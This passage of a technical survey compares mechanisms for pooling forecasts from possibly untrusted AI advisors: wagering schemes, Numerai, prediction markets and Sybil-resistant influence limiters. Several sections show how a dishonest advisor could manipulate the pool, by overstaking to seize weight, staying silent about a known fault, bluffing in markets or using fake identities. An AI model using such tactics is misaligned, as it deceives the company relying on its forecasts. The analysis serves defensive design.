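WALLA got worse as the pool grew. On BayesX its error rose almost sixfold between 4 and 12 copies, ending at about four times the informed copy's own error of 3.2. Yet the informed copy had the largest stake on every question, even in the pool of 12. The error probably rose because the uninformed copies never quite stopped staking. The last step of each wager network can output a stake close to zero but never zero, and the training target pushes stakes up. If each uninformed copy stakes a tenth as much as the informed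 one, three of them together hold 23% of the weight and eleven hold 52%. Ignoring stakes below some threshold might fix much of this, but Luo and colleagues don't report trying it.

On PubMedQA, the dilution affected the probabilities more than the answers. With eight copies, WALLA I still got 87.1% of the questions right, although its regret had risen to 9.3. Its output would still be usable for a company that only needs a yes or no, but not for one that weighs the probability of an outage against its cost.

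### When the models differ in skill

In another experiment, all four models answered the same questions with no extra documents. The questions came from MedMCQA, which is drawn from Indian medical entrance exams; MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; and ARC-Challenge, which consists of difficult school science questions. The researchers reused the wager networks trained on MMLU for ARC-Challenge.

| Accuracy | MedMCQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
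|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 79.8% (Aloe) | 87.2% (Gemma 2) | 90.4% (Gemma 2) |
| Equal weights | 76.5% | 85.2% | 87.4% |
| Confidence weights | 74.4% | 86.6% | 89.2% |
| Central stacking | 82.7% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| WALLA I | 81.2% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| WALLA II | 81.0% | 87.0% | 90.3% |

WALLA beat equal weights on all three datasets, but it is less clear here that a company needs stakes that vary by question. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the company would have done just as well by following Gemma 2 on every question, and a track-record rule would soon have identified Gemma 2. On MedMCQA, WALLA beat the best single model by more than a percentage point. But a plain average of Aloe and Llama 3.1, without the two weak models, scored 81.8%, slightly more than WALLA got from all four. Most of the gain in the Metaculus bot teams also came from leaving out weak forecasters. Luo and colleagues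 did not compare WALLA with WSU, Hedge or any other rule that learns one weight per model.

The researchers combined the two set-ups by giving one of the four models the relevant abstract from PubMedQA and sometimes giving another an irrelevant one. The irrelevant abstract lowered the accuracy of confidence weighting from 77.3% to 71.4%, but lowered WALLA I's only from 82.1% to 81.2%. When the researchers calibrated the models by adjusting how confident each forecast was, WALLA I reached 86.2% and 87.2% in the two conditions, higher than stacking with uncalibrated models.

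The payouts are less encouraging. On MedMCQA, BioMistral was right only 47.5% of the time but kept staking, and lost an average of 0.0054 per question. On MMLU, all four models lost on average, though Gemma 2's figure is highly uncertain. An advisor that stakes optimally never expects to lose under WALLA, but these models did not stake optimally, and an outside service with the same results would have reason to quit.

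The wager networks also needed a lot of training data. Even BayesX, the smallest training dataset, has 10,000 questions, 8,000 of which the networks trained on. A company with one question a week would need about 150 years to collect 8,000. It would have to train the networks on other questions with known answers and hope that what they learn carries over, as it did from MMLU to ARC-Challenge.

### What a dishonest advisor could do

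No participant in these experiments was adversarial. The researchers read the forecasts directly from the models' output probabilities, so no model could misreport, and every wager network learned to maximize its earnings. WALLA's resistance to manipulation rests on the theorem about honest reporting, which assumes that an advisor cares only about its payout.

An advisor that values influence as well as payout will stake too much, and a small excess barely lowers its expected payout. In the example with A and C, raising C's stake from 0.12 to 0.14 lowers its expected payout by 0.0001 and raises its weight from 86% to 87.5%.

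An advisor that wants a particular decision can go much further. Suppose A and C stake 0.14 between them, as before, and B wants the update installed no matter how much it loses. By staking 0.56, B gets 80% of the weight. With c₃ = 0.25, it can lose at most 0.64, made up of a charge of 0.08 and up to 0.56 on its score. Under WSU, B's weight on this question could not have exceeded 0.3. WALLA doesn't take past performance into account, so even a new advisor can get most of the weight by staking enough.

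The company could limit each stake to the balance the advisor has earned on earlier questions. Honest reporting remains optimal on any single question, because the proof holds for every stake. But the balance affects how much an advisor can stake later, which brings back the problems with advisors that plan ahead.

An advisor loses even less by staying silent than by lying. If it knows about a fault in the update and wants the installation to go ahead, it can stake zero. In the worked example, it would give up an expected gain of 0.0036 by doing so. A minimum stake would make silence harder, but it would also force advisors with nothing useful to say into the pool, where they would dilute the forecast.

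Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, does test a different approach with adversarial agents in the group. The method rewards each model for how much it improves the group's decision. It missed substantially fewer positive cases than standard robust ways of combining forecasts. The agents were conventional classifiers for tasks such as detecting network intrusions, not language models.

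Wang also argues that honest reporting is a dominant strategy under this payment, but it isn't when the company takes a simple average of the reports. Suppose the company acts when the average of two reports exceeds 0.5, and both kinds of error are equally costly. The first advisor reports 0.2 and the second believes 0.6. If the second reports honestly, the average is 0.4 and the company doesn't act, although the second advisor thinks it should. If the second reports 1 instead, the average rises to 0.6, so the company acts and that advisor expects to be paid more.

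Still, rewarding advisors for improving the pool addresses a weakness of WALLA, which rewards them for beating the others. An advisor that is slightly worse than the rest but makes different mistakes could improve the pool, yet its best stake under WALLA is zero.

### A market for forecasts

Some proposals pay for both skill and usefulness. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) describes a platform for buyers such as a wind-farm operator that wants to predict tomorrow's output. The buyer submits its own forecast and offers a price for improving on it. Sellers submit forecasts with stakes, and the platform combines them using the stakes as weights. Once the outcome is known, the sellers settle their stakes by the WSWM. If the combined forecast beat the buyer's, the platform divides the buyer's payment among the sellers who also beat the buyer, in proportion to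 stake times score.

In one example, three sellers stake 100 each and score 0.943, 0.845 and 0.483, while the buyer's own forecast scores 0.5 and its payment is 1,000. The best seller gains 546 and the worst loses 27.4. If the worst seller raises its stake to 500, its weight goes from 33% to 71%, and the score of the combined forecast falls from 0.867 to 0.822. Its loss under the WSWM formula rises to 58.7. (Raja and colleagues print 41.1, which is the loss for a stake of 200.) Staking five times as much only roughly doubles the seller's loss because its own bad score lowers the average it is compared with. WALLA I's baseline leaves that score out, so the same increase would multiply the loss by five, from 41.1 to 205.5, before the charge.

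Raja and colleagues call their payment "stimulant" because expected profits and losses both grow with the stake. The WSWM's problem therefore remains, because a seller indifferent to risk will still stake either the minimum or the maximum. The payment also doesn't guarantee that honesty is a seller's best strategy. Raja and colleagues claim only that sellers will usually know too little to manipulate it. Suppose the buyer and every seller give an event a probability of 0.5. An honest seller gets none of the buyer's payment because it can't beat the buyer's forecast. If it alone reports 0.6, it collects the whole payment whenever the event happens.

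The platform exists only in simulation. Raja and colleagues ran it on 24 hours of wind-power data with two and then four simulated sellers. With equal stakes, the combined forecast of all four scored a total of 21.01 out of 24, just below the 21.05 of the best single forecast. Since the sellers did not choose their stakes, the simulation can't show whether stakes would identify the better forecasts.

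### Numerai

Numerai, a hedge fund, weights stock predictions by the real money staked on them. Outside participants build machine-learning models that rank stocks and submit only the predictions. They can stake NMR, the company's cryptocurrency, on these predictions. According to Numerai's *Definitions*, the fund trades on the stake-weighted average of the submissions, which it calls the Meta Model.

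Numerai's *Staking* gives a reason for requiring stakes that would also apply to untrusted AI advisors. Random or adversarial submissions will sometimes score well by luck, so a good score alone is not enough to earn trust. Numerai scores models that have no stake but gives them no weight. A staked model earns more NMR if its score is positive. If the score is negative, Numerai destroys part of the stake, so neither the company nor any rival profits from the loss.

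Numerai planned a new payout formula for its main tournament, starting with a round due to open on November 6, 2026. Under this formula, the return on a stake is

8 × (correlation with the target) + 32 × (contribution to the Meta Model),

with limits of +200% and −100%. The formula before it was 3 × correlation + 15 × contribution, with limits of +100% and −100%. Both parts of the new formula first remove the influence of certain common factors. A model with a correlation of 0.02 and a contribution of 0.005 would earn 0.16 + 0.16 = 32% on its stake. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* explains how the basic version of the contribution score works. It takes out the part of a model's predictions that follows the Meta Model and measures how well the remainder tracks the target. A perfect copy of the Meta Model contributes nothing, while a model with its own useful signal can earn a lot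 even if its overall correlation is modest. WALLA has no such reward for being different.

Numerai's stakes are a crude measure of who knows most about what. Each stake covers a whole ranking of stocks, and the usual automated settings stake a fixed amount every round. Within the limits, the return per token doesn't depend on the size of the stake, so a confident participant has a reason to stake as much as it can afford. Weight therefore reflects wealth and appetite for risk as well as skill. The new formula's uneven limits on gains and losses could also reward gambling. A model with equal chances of a raw return of +200% and −200% would gain 200% or lose 100%, for an average profit of 50%.

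Bad models also lose influence slowly. Numerai's *Scoring* puts the time from submission to final score at about 12 weeks, and new rounds keep opening, so a participant can have stakes in 64 unresolved rounds at once. A saboteur could influence all of them before losing any tokens. After a loss, the "constant" setting tops up the stake from the owner's spare balance, so an advisor at Numerai can buy back weight that under WSU it could regain only by forecasting well.

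Numerai has kept adjusting how stakes count. Until February 2025, its separate cryptocurrency tournament measured contributions against a Meta Model that ignored the size of stakes above a minimum of 1 NMR. It then switched to the stake-weighted version. Outsiders can't check whether stake weighting improves the fund's results, because the company discloses neither the fund's performance nor the Meta Model it trades on, according to Numerai's *FAQ*.

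## How a prediction market does the same job

Under WALLA, each advisor sends in a forecast, and the operator combines the forecasts by a formula. In a prediction market, the advisors instead trade outage contracts like those in the parimutuel mechanism, and the price serves as the combined forecast. Each contract pays 1 if there is an outage, so an advisor that puts the probability at 0.8 should buy at any price below 0.8 and sell at any price above it. An advisor's wealth serves as its weight, because an advisor that has traded well can afford to move the price further next time.

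### Bettors who follow the Kelly rule

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, asked how good the price would be if every trader used the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth so that wealth grows as fast as possible over a long series of bets. At a price of x, a trader that puts the probability of an outage at p spends a fraction (p − x)/(1 − x) of its wealth on outage contracts if p > x. If p < x, it spends a fraction (x − p)/x on no-outage contracts, which cost 1 − x.

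Suppose advisors D and E each hold half the wealth, and D puts the probability of an outage at 0.8 while E puts it at 0.4. At a price of 0.6 per outage contract, D spends half its wealth, 0.25, on 0.417 outage contracts. E spends a third of its wealth, 0.167, on 0.417 no-outage contracts. These quantities match, so the market clears at 0.6. If there is an outage, D ends up with 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.417 = 0.667 and E with 0.333. If there is none, D has 0.25 and E has 0.75.

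In general, with wᵢ for advisor i's share of the wealth, the price is

x = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ,

which is the linear pool again. After an outage, advisor i's share becomes wᵢpᵢ/x, and after no outage it becomes wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − x). This is Bayes' rule. A company that first thought D and E equally likely to have the right probabilities should, after an outage, think D twice as likely, because D gave the outage twice the probability.

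With A, B and C the price is 0.60, as before. Wealth moves much faster than weight does under WSU. After one outage, C's share drops from 0.2 to 0.033, whereas WSU with η = 0.1 would leave it at 0.188. An accurate advisor can also lose wealth quickly through bad luck. If A is right that the probability is 0.8, it still loses half its wealth one time in five. An advisor that bets on a probability of 0 loses everything if the event happens, and can never recover.

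The market's regret is remarkably small. Beygelzimer and colleagues measure it by log loss, which is −ln of the probability given to whatever happened. If L is the market's total log loss and Lᵢ is advisor i's, then advisor i's final share of the wealth is wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ). No share can exceed 1, so

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

If ten advisors start with equal wealth, the market's total log loss is at most 2.3 more than the best advisor's, no matter how many questions there are or who chooses the outcomes. WSU's bound, which is for squared loss, grows with the number of questions. A saboteur that first gets rich on good forecasts can later do at most as much damage as those forecasts prevented, plus 2.3. Like any regret bound, this limits only the total loss, so the damage could still fall on the question that matters most.

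Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 Kelly bettors with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs about an event that had a 50% chance of occurring in each of 150 rounds. The price closely followed the frequency of the event so far, purely because wealth moved between the bettors, since none of them learned anything.

### Why Kelly betting isn't truthful

These results assume that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which an advisor with half the money can hardly do. Suppose D knows that E believes 0.4 and that E bets by the Kelly rule. If D wants to maximize the expected logarithm of its wealth, it should trade as if it believed 0.69, which lowers the price to 0.545. If D wants to maximize its expected wealth instead, it should trade as if it believed 0.84. With that same goal, but only 1% of the wealth and everyone else believing 0.4, it should trade as if it were certain. A company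 that collected reports and placed Kelly bets on the advisors' behalf would therefore get distorted reports from advisors that care about expected wealth.

Many gamblers bet only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as betting the full amount on a belief of λp + (1 − λ)x, where p is the trader's own probability and x is the market price. The price is then the average of the traders' own beliefs, weighted by wealth times λ, so an advisor can express its confidence on each question, as it can under WALLA. If E halves its bet while D doesn't, the price rises from 0.6 to 0.667.

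An advisor's influence also depends on how well it bets. An accurate advisor that sizes its bets badly can lose its wealth to a less accurate Kelly bettor, so Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest offering Kelly betting as a built-in option.

### A market maker that always trades

D could buy only because E wanted to sell. A small panel may have no willing counterparty, and fully rational advisors would treat any offer to trade as a warning. Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) solves this with an automated market maker, sponsored by the company, that always quotes a price. Anyone may change the current probability if they agree to pay the previous forecaster's score and collect their own. With the logarithmic score, a trader that moves the price from x to y earns b × ln(y/x) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − y)/(1 − x)) if it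 doesn't. The company chooses the constant b.

The same rule works as a shop that sells contracts. If traders hold q₁ outage contracts and q₀ no-outage contracts, they have paid in total the increase since opening in the cost function

C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₀/b)),

and the current price of an outage contract is e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₀/b)). Say that b is 100 credits and the price opens at 0.5. To raise it to 0.8, A must buy 138.6 outage contracts, which cost 91.6 credits. B then decides that A went too far and moves the price to 0.7.

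| | Price move | Profit after an outage | Profit after no outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 0.8 | 47.0 | −91.6 |
| B | 0.8 to 0.7 | −13.4 | 40.5 |
| Company | | −33.6 | 51.1 |

The payments in between cancel, so the company's bill depends only on the opening and closing prices. Ten more advisors could trade along the way at no extra cost. The company can lose at most b × ln 2, which is 69.3 credits here, or b × ln N with N possible outcomes. With one trader, the mechanism is a scoring rule. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) offers this as the answer to thin trade.

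The market can also price combinations of events. For instance, advisors could bet that the third update will fail if the first one does, which is useful when updates share a component. Hanson proves that with the logarithmic rule, such a bet doesn't change the price of the condition, and covering all combinations doesn't raise the sponsor's maximum expected cost. However, the computation can become very heavy.

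A bad advisor's balance limits how far it can move the price. If C has 20 credits and must be able to cover its losses, it can push the price from 0.8 down to only 0.655. With b = 25, it could push the price down to 0.359. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (2023) describes the trade-off in choosing b for markets in general: a low b makes prices unstable, and a high b slows convergence. A high b also raises the maximum subsidy. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a forum post, argues that b should reflect how much the question matters.

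Other advisors can also profit by undoing the harm. If a richer C pushed the price from 0.8 to 0.1, an advisor that still believed the probability was 0.8 could expect to earn 136 credits by moving the price back. But it would need time to trade, because the last trade sets the forecast, and enough credit to cover a loss of 150 if there were no outage. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) reports that experiments with manipulation in ordinary two-sided markets have had mixed results.

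### The link to learning algorithms

Chen and Vaughan (2010) prove in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* that the price formula and Hedge are the same algorithm. The possible outcomes correspond to Hedge's experts, and trades correspond to losses. Buying contracts on an outcome acts as a negative loss and raises that outcome's weight, which is its price. A's purchase of 138.6 contracts multiplies the weight on an outage by e^(138.6/100) = 4, turning even odds into 4 to 1.

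A limit on the market maker's losses also gives a limit on regret. If the market maker can lose at most B, and φ measures how sharply prices react to trades, the matching algorithm has regret of at most √(2BφT) over T rounds. For the logarithmic rule, B is b × ln N and φ is 2/b. A larger b raises the maximum loss and reduces the price's sensitivity by the same factor, so b cancels and the bound is 2√(T ln N). More generally, every market maker with a convex cost function corresponds to a version of Follow the Regularized Leader and, under mild conditions, to a proper scoring rule.

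A designer has little reason to look outside this family. In *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010) show that the cost function must be convex if prices are smooth and the market meets four requirements: splitting a purchase doesn't change its total cost, buying a contract never lowers its price, nobody can lock in a profit against the market maker, and traders can move prices to match any belief.

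The correspondence does not show that the market finds the best advisor, because the traders don't play the role of the experts in it. The Kelly result is relevant to that question, but it applies only when traders bet by the Kelly rule.

### What advisors learn from each other's trades

A market can produce a forecast that no weighted average of the advisors' reports could. Suppose an outage starts at even odds, A's evidence alone supports 0.8, B's alone supports 0.6, and the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. A moves the price to 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. B sees the trade, multiplies those odds by its own 3 to 2 to get 6 to 1, and moves the price to 0.857. Any weighted average of the two reports would lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

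The gain is larger when the outcome depends on a combination of facts held by different advisors. Suppose an outage happens if and only if the update changes a file format and the billing software still reads the old one. A knows whether the first condition holds, B knows whether the second does, and each condition had even odds. If both hold, each advisor alone puts the probability of an outage at 0.5, and pooling their estimates also gives 0.5. In a market, A would move the price from 0.25 to 0.5, and B would then know enough to move it to 1.

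### Bluffing and waiting

If A can trade again after B, it has a reason not to trade honestly in that second case. Chen and colleagues analyze this game with two coins instead of the two facts. Suppose A learns that the format hasn't changed, so an outage is impossible. With b = 100, honestly selling until the price falls from 0.25 to 0 earns A 28.8 credits.

A could instead buy, pushing the price to 0.5 as if the format had changed. That trade loses 40.5 credits, but if B knows that the billing software reads the old format, B raises the price further, and A can then sell down to 0. If B fully trusted A's first trade, B would raise the price to 1 and A's profit would be unlimited, so honest trading can't be an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own).

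If A can only choose between honesty and this bluff, in equilibrium it bluffs one time in three when it knows there can be no outage, and B moves the price only to 0.75. Bluffing then either loses A 40.5 credits or gains it 98.1, an average gain of 28.8, the same as from honesty. Overall, one time in twelve the company would see a price of 0.75 for an outage that cannot happen, until A's last trade corrects it.

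A earns even more, 34.7 credits on average, if it waits until B has traded honestly. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives waiting as the equilibrium under the logarithmic rule whenever two traders' information is complementary, meaning that each piece is worth more to someone who has the other.

### When honest trading is an equilibrium

The simplest safeguard is to let each advisor trade once, in an order the company sets. An advisor making its last trade faces an ordinary proper scoring rule, so it reports its belief if it cares only about its expected profit on this question. In the example, A would trade honestly and B would then combine the two facts.

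When advisors can trade repeatedly, whether they trade honestly depends on how their evidence is related. Chen and colleagues prove that if each advisor's evidence is independent of the others' once the outcome is fixed, immediate honest trading is the only equilibrium. Their example is a batch of products made from good or poor materials, where each buyer knows only whether their own unit broke. If the evidence is instead independent before the outcome is known, as with the two coins, honest trading is not an equilibrium.

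*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives general conditions under which traders reveal their information immediately or delay. A barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes, because each tells you less about rain once you have the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close. Traders who hold substitutes, in a suitably strong sense, rush to reveal what they know in every equilibrium, while those who hold strong complements delay as long as possible. The converses also hold. For example, if the information isn't strongly substitutable, there is some order of trading in which no equilibrium reveals everything at once. Chen and Waggoner also tried to design scoring rules that would turn any given information into substitutes, with mostly negative results.

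AI advisors could hold either substitutes or complements. Models that have read much the same material hold near-substitutes and should race to trade. Agents that each search a different set of private files may well hold complements. Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2020) point out in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* that traders who race may spend too much on being first.

Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the payments for later trades. The price then approaches the full-information forecast exponentially fast in any equilibrium, at a rate that depends on the discount and on how complementary the traders' information is. But the company also pays less for news that really does arrive late. Strategic trading can still lead to the right price without a discount. *Gaming Dynamic Parimutuel Markets* cites Ostrovsky's finding that the price ends up reflecting everything the traders know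 if a condition called separability holds.

### Trials with language models

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) tested whether betting improves models' forecasts. Six language models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predicted which answers would be right. In nine control runs, the predicting models said only yes or no. In nine betting runs, they started with a million fictional coins and also staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Each condition produced 5,400 predictions, and the predicting models got their results after every 25 questions.

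The stakes were more informative than overall accuracy, which was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.089). Accuracy rose by 12.0 points between the first and last rounds with betting and by 2.9 points without (p = 0.011), but part of that gap arose because accuracy started lower with betting, at 75.3% compared with 79.4%.

| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct |
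|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The payment rule doesn't explain this pattern. At even odds, a model maximizing its average coins would have put the maximum on its ten surest bets in the first round and almost nothing on the rest, but the models varied their stakes with their confidence. It was also easy to be confident, because four of the six answering models were right at least 90% of the time. In three runs a model slightly overspent its budget, so the operator has to enforce the limits. Most importantly, each model bet alone, with no price, no trading and no other bettors to bluff.

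The other trial has a market maker but no stakes. It builds on *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020), a proposal for training a model to answer questions. One model predicts what a person will conclude after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model earns reward for any argument that shifts the prediction, and the process repeats until the prediction stops moving. Hubinger compares the first model to a market maker and the second to a trader. Both must optimize only for the current step, because a trader that planned ahead would release its information in tiny pieces to collect a reward for each. The outcome being predicted is a person's opinion, so the prediction can settle on a falsehood if false arguments persuade people better than true ones.

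In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) built a simpler version without a person. The same model plays both parts, for at most ten rounds or until its last three predictions are within 0.2 of one another. They ran 16 models on five sets of factual and ethical questions and compared each model's final accuracy with the accuracy of its first answer. The Qwen models gained between 6 and 10 points on average. The GPT and Llama models gained less, and accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 results. The comparison can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of extra time to reconsider. Gho and colleagues assumed good faith on both sides and didn't test deceptive traders.

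So the theory of bluffing has no counterpart yet in these experiments, and the WALLA experiments involved no trading either.

### Choosing between a market and a one-shot wager

For a panel like A, B and C, sealed reports and a wager are usually better than a market. They need no subsidy under the WSWM or WSU, no advisor can see and exploit another's report, and an advisor's weight caps its effect on the forecast. If the company knows that the advisors' evidence is independent given the outcome, it can combine 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.857 by multiplying the odds itself, without a market.

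A market is worth its subsidy when the advisors know how their information fits together and the company doesn't, or when news keeps arriving and the company needs a current forecast throughout. In the first case, advisors have the strongest reason to bluff or wait, because their information is worth most in combination, so limiting each advisor to one trade is a sensible compromise. The company should have the advisors it trusts least trade first, so that the others can correct them, and keep each advisor's balance small relative to b. Open trading suits larger groups with overlapping information, where many traders are ready to profit from a bad price before the company acts on it.

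## How to limit what fake identities can gain

A company knows who its advisors are when it signs contracts with three firms, but not when anyone can join the panel through a website. Someone with one AI model can then enter it under sixteen names at little extra cost.

A party can use fake identities, or Sybils, in two kinds of attack. It can split its existing stake among several accounts, or it can open new accounts to collect the starting weight each newcomer receives. The WSWM and WSU make splitting a stake pointless, but they don't stop a party from collecting starting weight through new accounts, even though the literature calls the WSWM "sybilproof".

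### Splitting an existing stake

Under the WSWM, an account with wager m and score s gets back m(1 + s − s̄), where s̄ is the wager-weighted average score. If a party divides m into m₁ and m₂ and sends the same report from both accounts, s̄ stays the same, and the two payouts add up to

m₁(1 + s − s̄) + m₂(1 + s − s̄) = m(1 + s − s̄).

After the outage in the running example, A's stake of 0.5 returned 0.595. If A had split it into 0.3 and 0.2 across two accounts, they would have returned 0.357 and 0.238, the same total. Sending different reports from the two accounts doesn't help either, because the party's reports affect its total payout only through (1 − m/M)(m₁s₁ + m₂s₂), and an honest report maximizes the expected value of both s₁ and s₂.

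WSU multiplies each weight by 1 − ηL, and two accounts with the same report have the same relative loss L. With η = 0.1, A's two accounts would grow to 0.3057 and 0.2038, again the same total as one account with 0.5095. Splitting an account also leaves its total weight unchanged in multiplicative weights, Hedge and a market of Kelly bettors, because they too multiply each account's weight by a factor that doesn't depend on how large that weight is.

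Other rules the company adds may still depend on the number of accounts. A cap of 0.3 on any advisor's weight would not restrain A if it held two accounts with 0.25 each. In a prediction market that allows each advisor one trade, a party with two accounts can bluff with the first and profit by correcting the price with the second. Splitting also weakens the threat of expulsion. If A spreads its 0.5 evenly over five accounts and loses one for lying, the other four still hold 0.4 of the remaining 0.9, or 44%.

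### Splitting under WALLA

WALLA doesn't stop an advisor from gaining by splitting its wager across fake identities. Its charge is quadratic, so one wager of 0.2 is charged twice as much as two wagers of 0.1 combined. Luo and colleagues don't discuss fake identities, so the figures below are calculated from their payout formula for WALLA I.

Suppose the other advisors wager 1 in total, c₃ is 0.5, and a party expects to score 0.1 above their average. With one identity, its best wager is 0.1. It expects to earn 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 0.005 and holds 0.1/1.1 = 9.1% of the weight.

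With two identities that wager 0.1 each, each one's baseline includes the other's good score, so each one's advantage shrinks to 0.1/1.1 = 0.0909. Together they earn 2 × 0.1 × (0.0909 − 0.05) = 0.0082 and hold 0.2/1.2 = 16.7% of the weight. The party earns 64% more than it would with one identity, although it has no additional information. It can earn slightly more by lowering both wagers to 0.085, and more again by adding identities.

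| Identities | Best wager for each | Share of the weight | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 9.1% | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 14.5% | 0.0084 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 33% | 0.0220 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 61% | 0.0491 |

As the number of identities grows, the charge nearly disappears and the party's gain approaches what the WSWM would pay on the same total wager. The party then does best by wagering as much as possible, which is the problem WALLA was meant to solve.

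A party that wants influence more than profit gains even more from splitting its wager across accounts. To hold 80% of the weight here, it must wager 4. The charge is 8 if it uses one account and 0.08 if it splits the wager evenly among a hundred. The operator's deficit stays within its usual bound, but the stakes no longer indicate who knows most. The company can restore the charge by adding up a party's wagers before squaring them, if it knows which accounts belong to that party.

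### Collecting fresh weight

WSU starts each of K advisors with a weight of 1/K. Freeman and colleagues treat K as given, but on an open panel an attacker can raise it by registering more accounts. Suppose four honest advisors join and a fifth party registers 16 copies of the same model. The copies start with 80% of the total weight, whereas a single account would start with 20%. If the honest advisors report 0.8 and the copies report 0.1, the pooled forecast is 0.24, compared with 0.66 if there were only one copy.

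Fake identities raise the regret bound only slowly, because they do harm by lowering the best advisor's starting weight, which then grows back exponentially. For 1,000 questions, 2√(T ln K) is about 80 with 5 advisors and about 109 with 20. A million fake identities would raise it only to about 235, although the guarantee would then be nearly worthless.

The company has to use the forecasts while the copies lose weight. If an outage followed every time, with the same reports and η = 0.1, the copies' share of the weight would take about 18 questions to fall from 80% to 50%, and about 36 to fall to 20%, the share a single account would have started with. At one question a week, reaching 20% would take more than eight months.

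Fake identities do more harm to mechanisms that treat all advisors equally on every question. The bound for FPL-ELF, the penalty lottery of Komiyama and colleagues, grows with √K, so it doubles when the panel grows from 5 to 20 advisors, while WSU's bound rises by 36%. If 16 of those 20 advisors are copies, four in five of the lottery's draws go to a copy.

### The influence limiter

The company can cap the harm each newcomer can do at a fixed amount, instead of giving it a share of the total. Resnick and Sami describe such an algorithm, which they published in 2007, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. They designed it for websites that recommend films or news stories, where people with something to sell have a reason to submit false ratings. On the news site Digg, for example, a side market had emerged where people could pay for votes on their articles.

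In the influence limiter, raters report one after another, as traders do in a prediction market. Once the outcome is known, the system checks whether each rater's report moved the prediction toward or away from it. The system limits the harm a rater can do with its next report to the good the rater has done so far plus a small constant, c/n. The number n is how many fake identities the designer wants to withstand, and c is the total damage the designer will accept from all of them.

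For the outage forecasts, it could work as follows. Each advisor has a reputation R, which starts at c/n. If the forecast stands at q and the advisor reports p, the company moves the forecast to

(1 − β)q + βp, where β is R or 1, whichever is smaller.

After the outcome, R changes by β × (loss of q − loss of p). Losses lie between 0 and 1, so R can't fall by more than β and never drops below zero. Because squared loss is convex, the harm to the forecast never exceeds the drop in reputation. An advisor's net harm over all questions is therefore at most c/n, and the total net harm from n identities is at most c, however many advisors are honest. The report affects the advisor's reputation only through the loss of p, so an advisor that wants more influence does best by reporting its belief.

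Suppose c = 1 and n = 20, so each newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.05. Established advisors have put the forecast at 0.8, and then 16 copies each report 0. The first copy lowers the forecast to 0.76, and all 16 lower it to 0.35. If there is an outage, the company's loss is 0.42 instead of 0.04. The copies do serious harm on that one question, but their combined reputation falls from 0.80 to 0.17. Under WSU with η = 0.1, the same reports would cut their combined weight from 80% to 78%.

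The attacker can't get around this by having one account damage the forecast and another repair it. Together, the accounts never gain more reputation than the amount by which they improved the forecast, so they have to improve it before they can do more than c of harm.

As with regret, the limit applies only to the total harm, which may still fall on an important question. The influence limiter is riskier here than a linear pool, because an advisor whose reputation has reached 1 can replace the whole forecast with its own report. Resnick and Sami also count only the immediate effect of each rating. If a false report misleads later raters, the limiter doesn't lower the liar's reputation for those raters' mistakes.

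### What protection costs honest advisors

An honest newcomer starts with the same small reputation as a fake one. Suppose its loss is always 0.2 lower than that of the forecast in place before it reports. Its reputation grows by 20% per question and takes 17 questions to rise from 0.05 to 1. Over those questions, the company moves the forecast an average of only 31% of the way toward the newcomer's reports. If the company wants to withstand 200 fake identities instead of 20, the newcomer starts at 0.005 and needs 30 questions. Each further tenfold increase in that number adds 12 or 13 questions.

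Resnick and Sami prove that this pattern is general. The influence limiter discards information of order at most log(n/c) from each honest rater, and any system with the same protection must discard that much in the worst case.

The proof of the second result uses attackers that rate at random. Suppose 1,024 accounts guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. On average, one of them gets all ten right, and its record looks just like a perfect advisor's. With about a million accounts, the same happens after 20 questions. The company has to withhold trust until a record is too long to be luck, and that length grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts. Honest advisors have to wait too, because the company can't yet tell them from the guessers. If the number of accounts had no limit, the company would have to ignore everyone.

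### DSybil

*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, gives a strong guarantee with a similar logarithmic penalty, but for a different task. The system helps a user choose an item, such as a news story or a file to download, from a set in which at least a certain fraction is good. Other users vote for items they consider good. The user tries one item per round and tells the system whether it was good.

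Even under the worst possible attack, the user ends up with on the order of D log M bad items, and Yu and colleagues prove that no system can improve on this order. M is the largest number of fake votes on any one item. D is the smallest number of honest voters who together have voted for a large share of the good items, say 60%. D was small in the real website data they studied because a few enthusiasts vote on many items.

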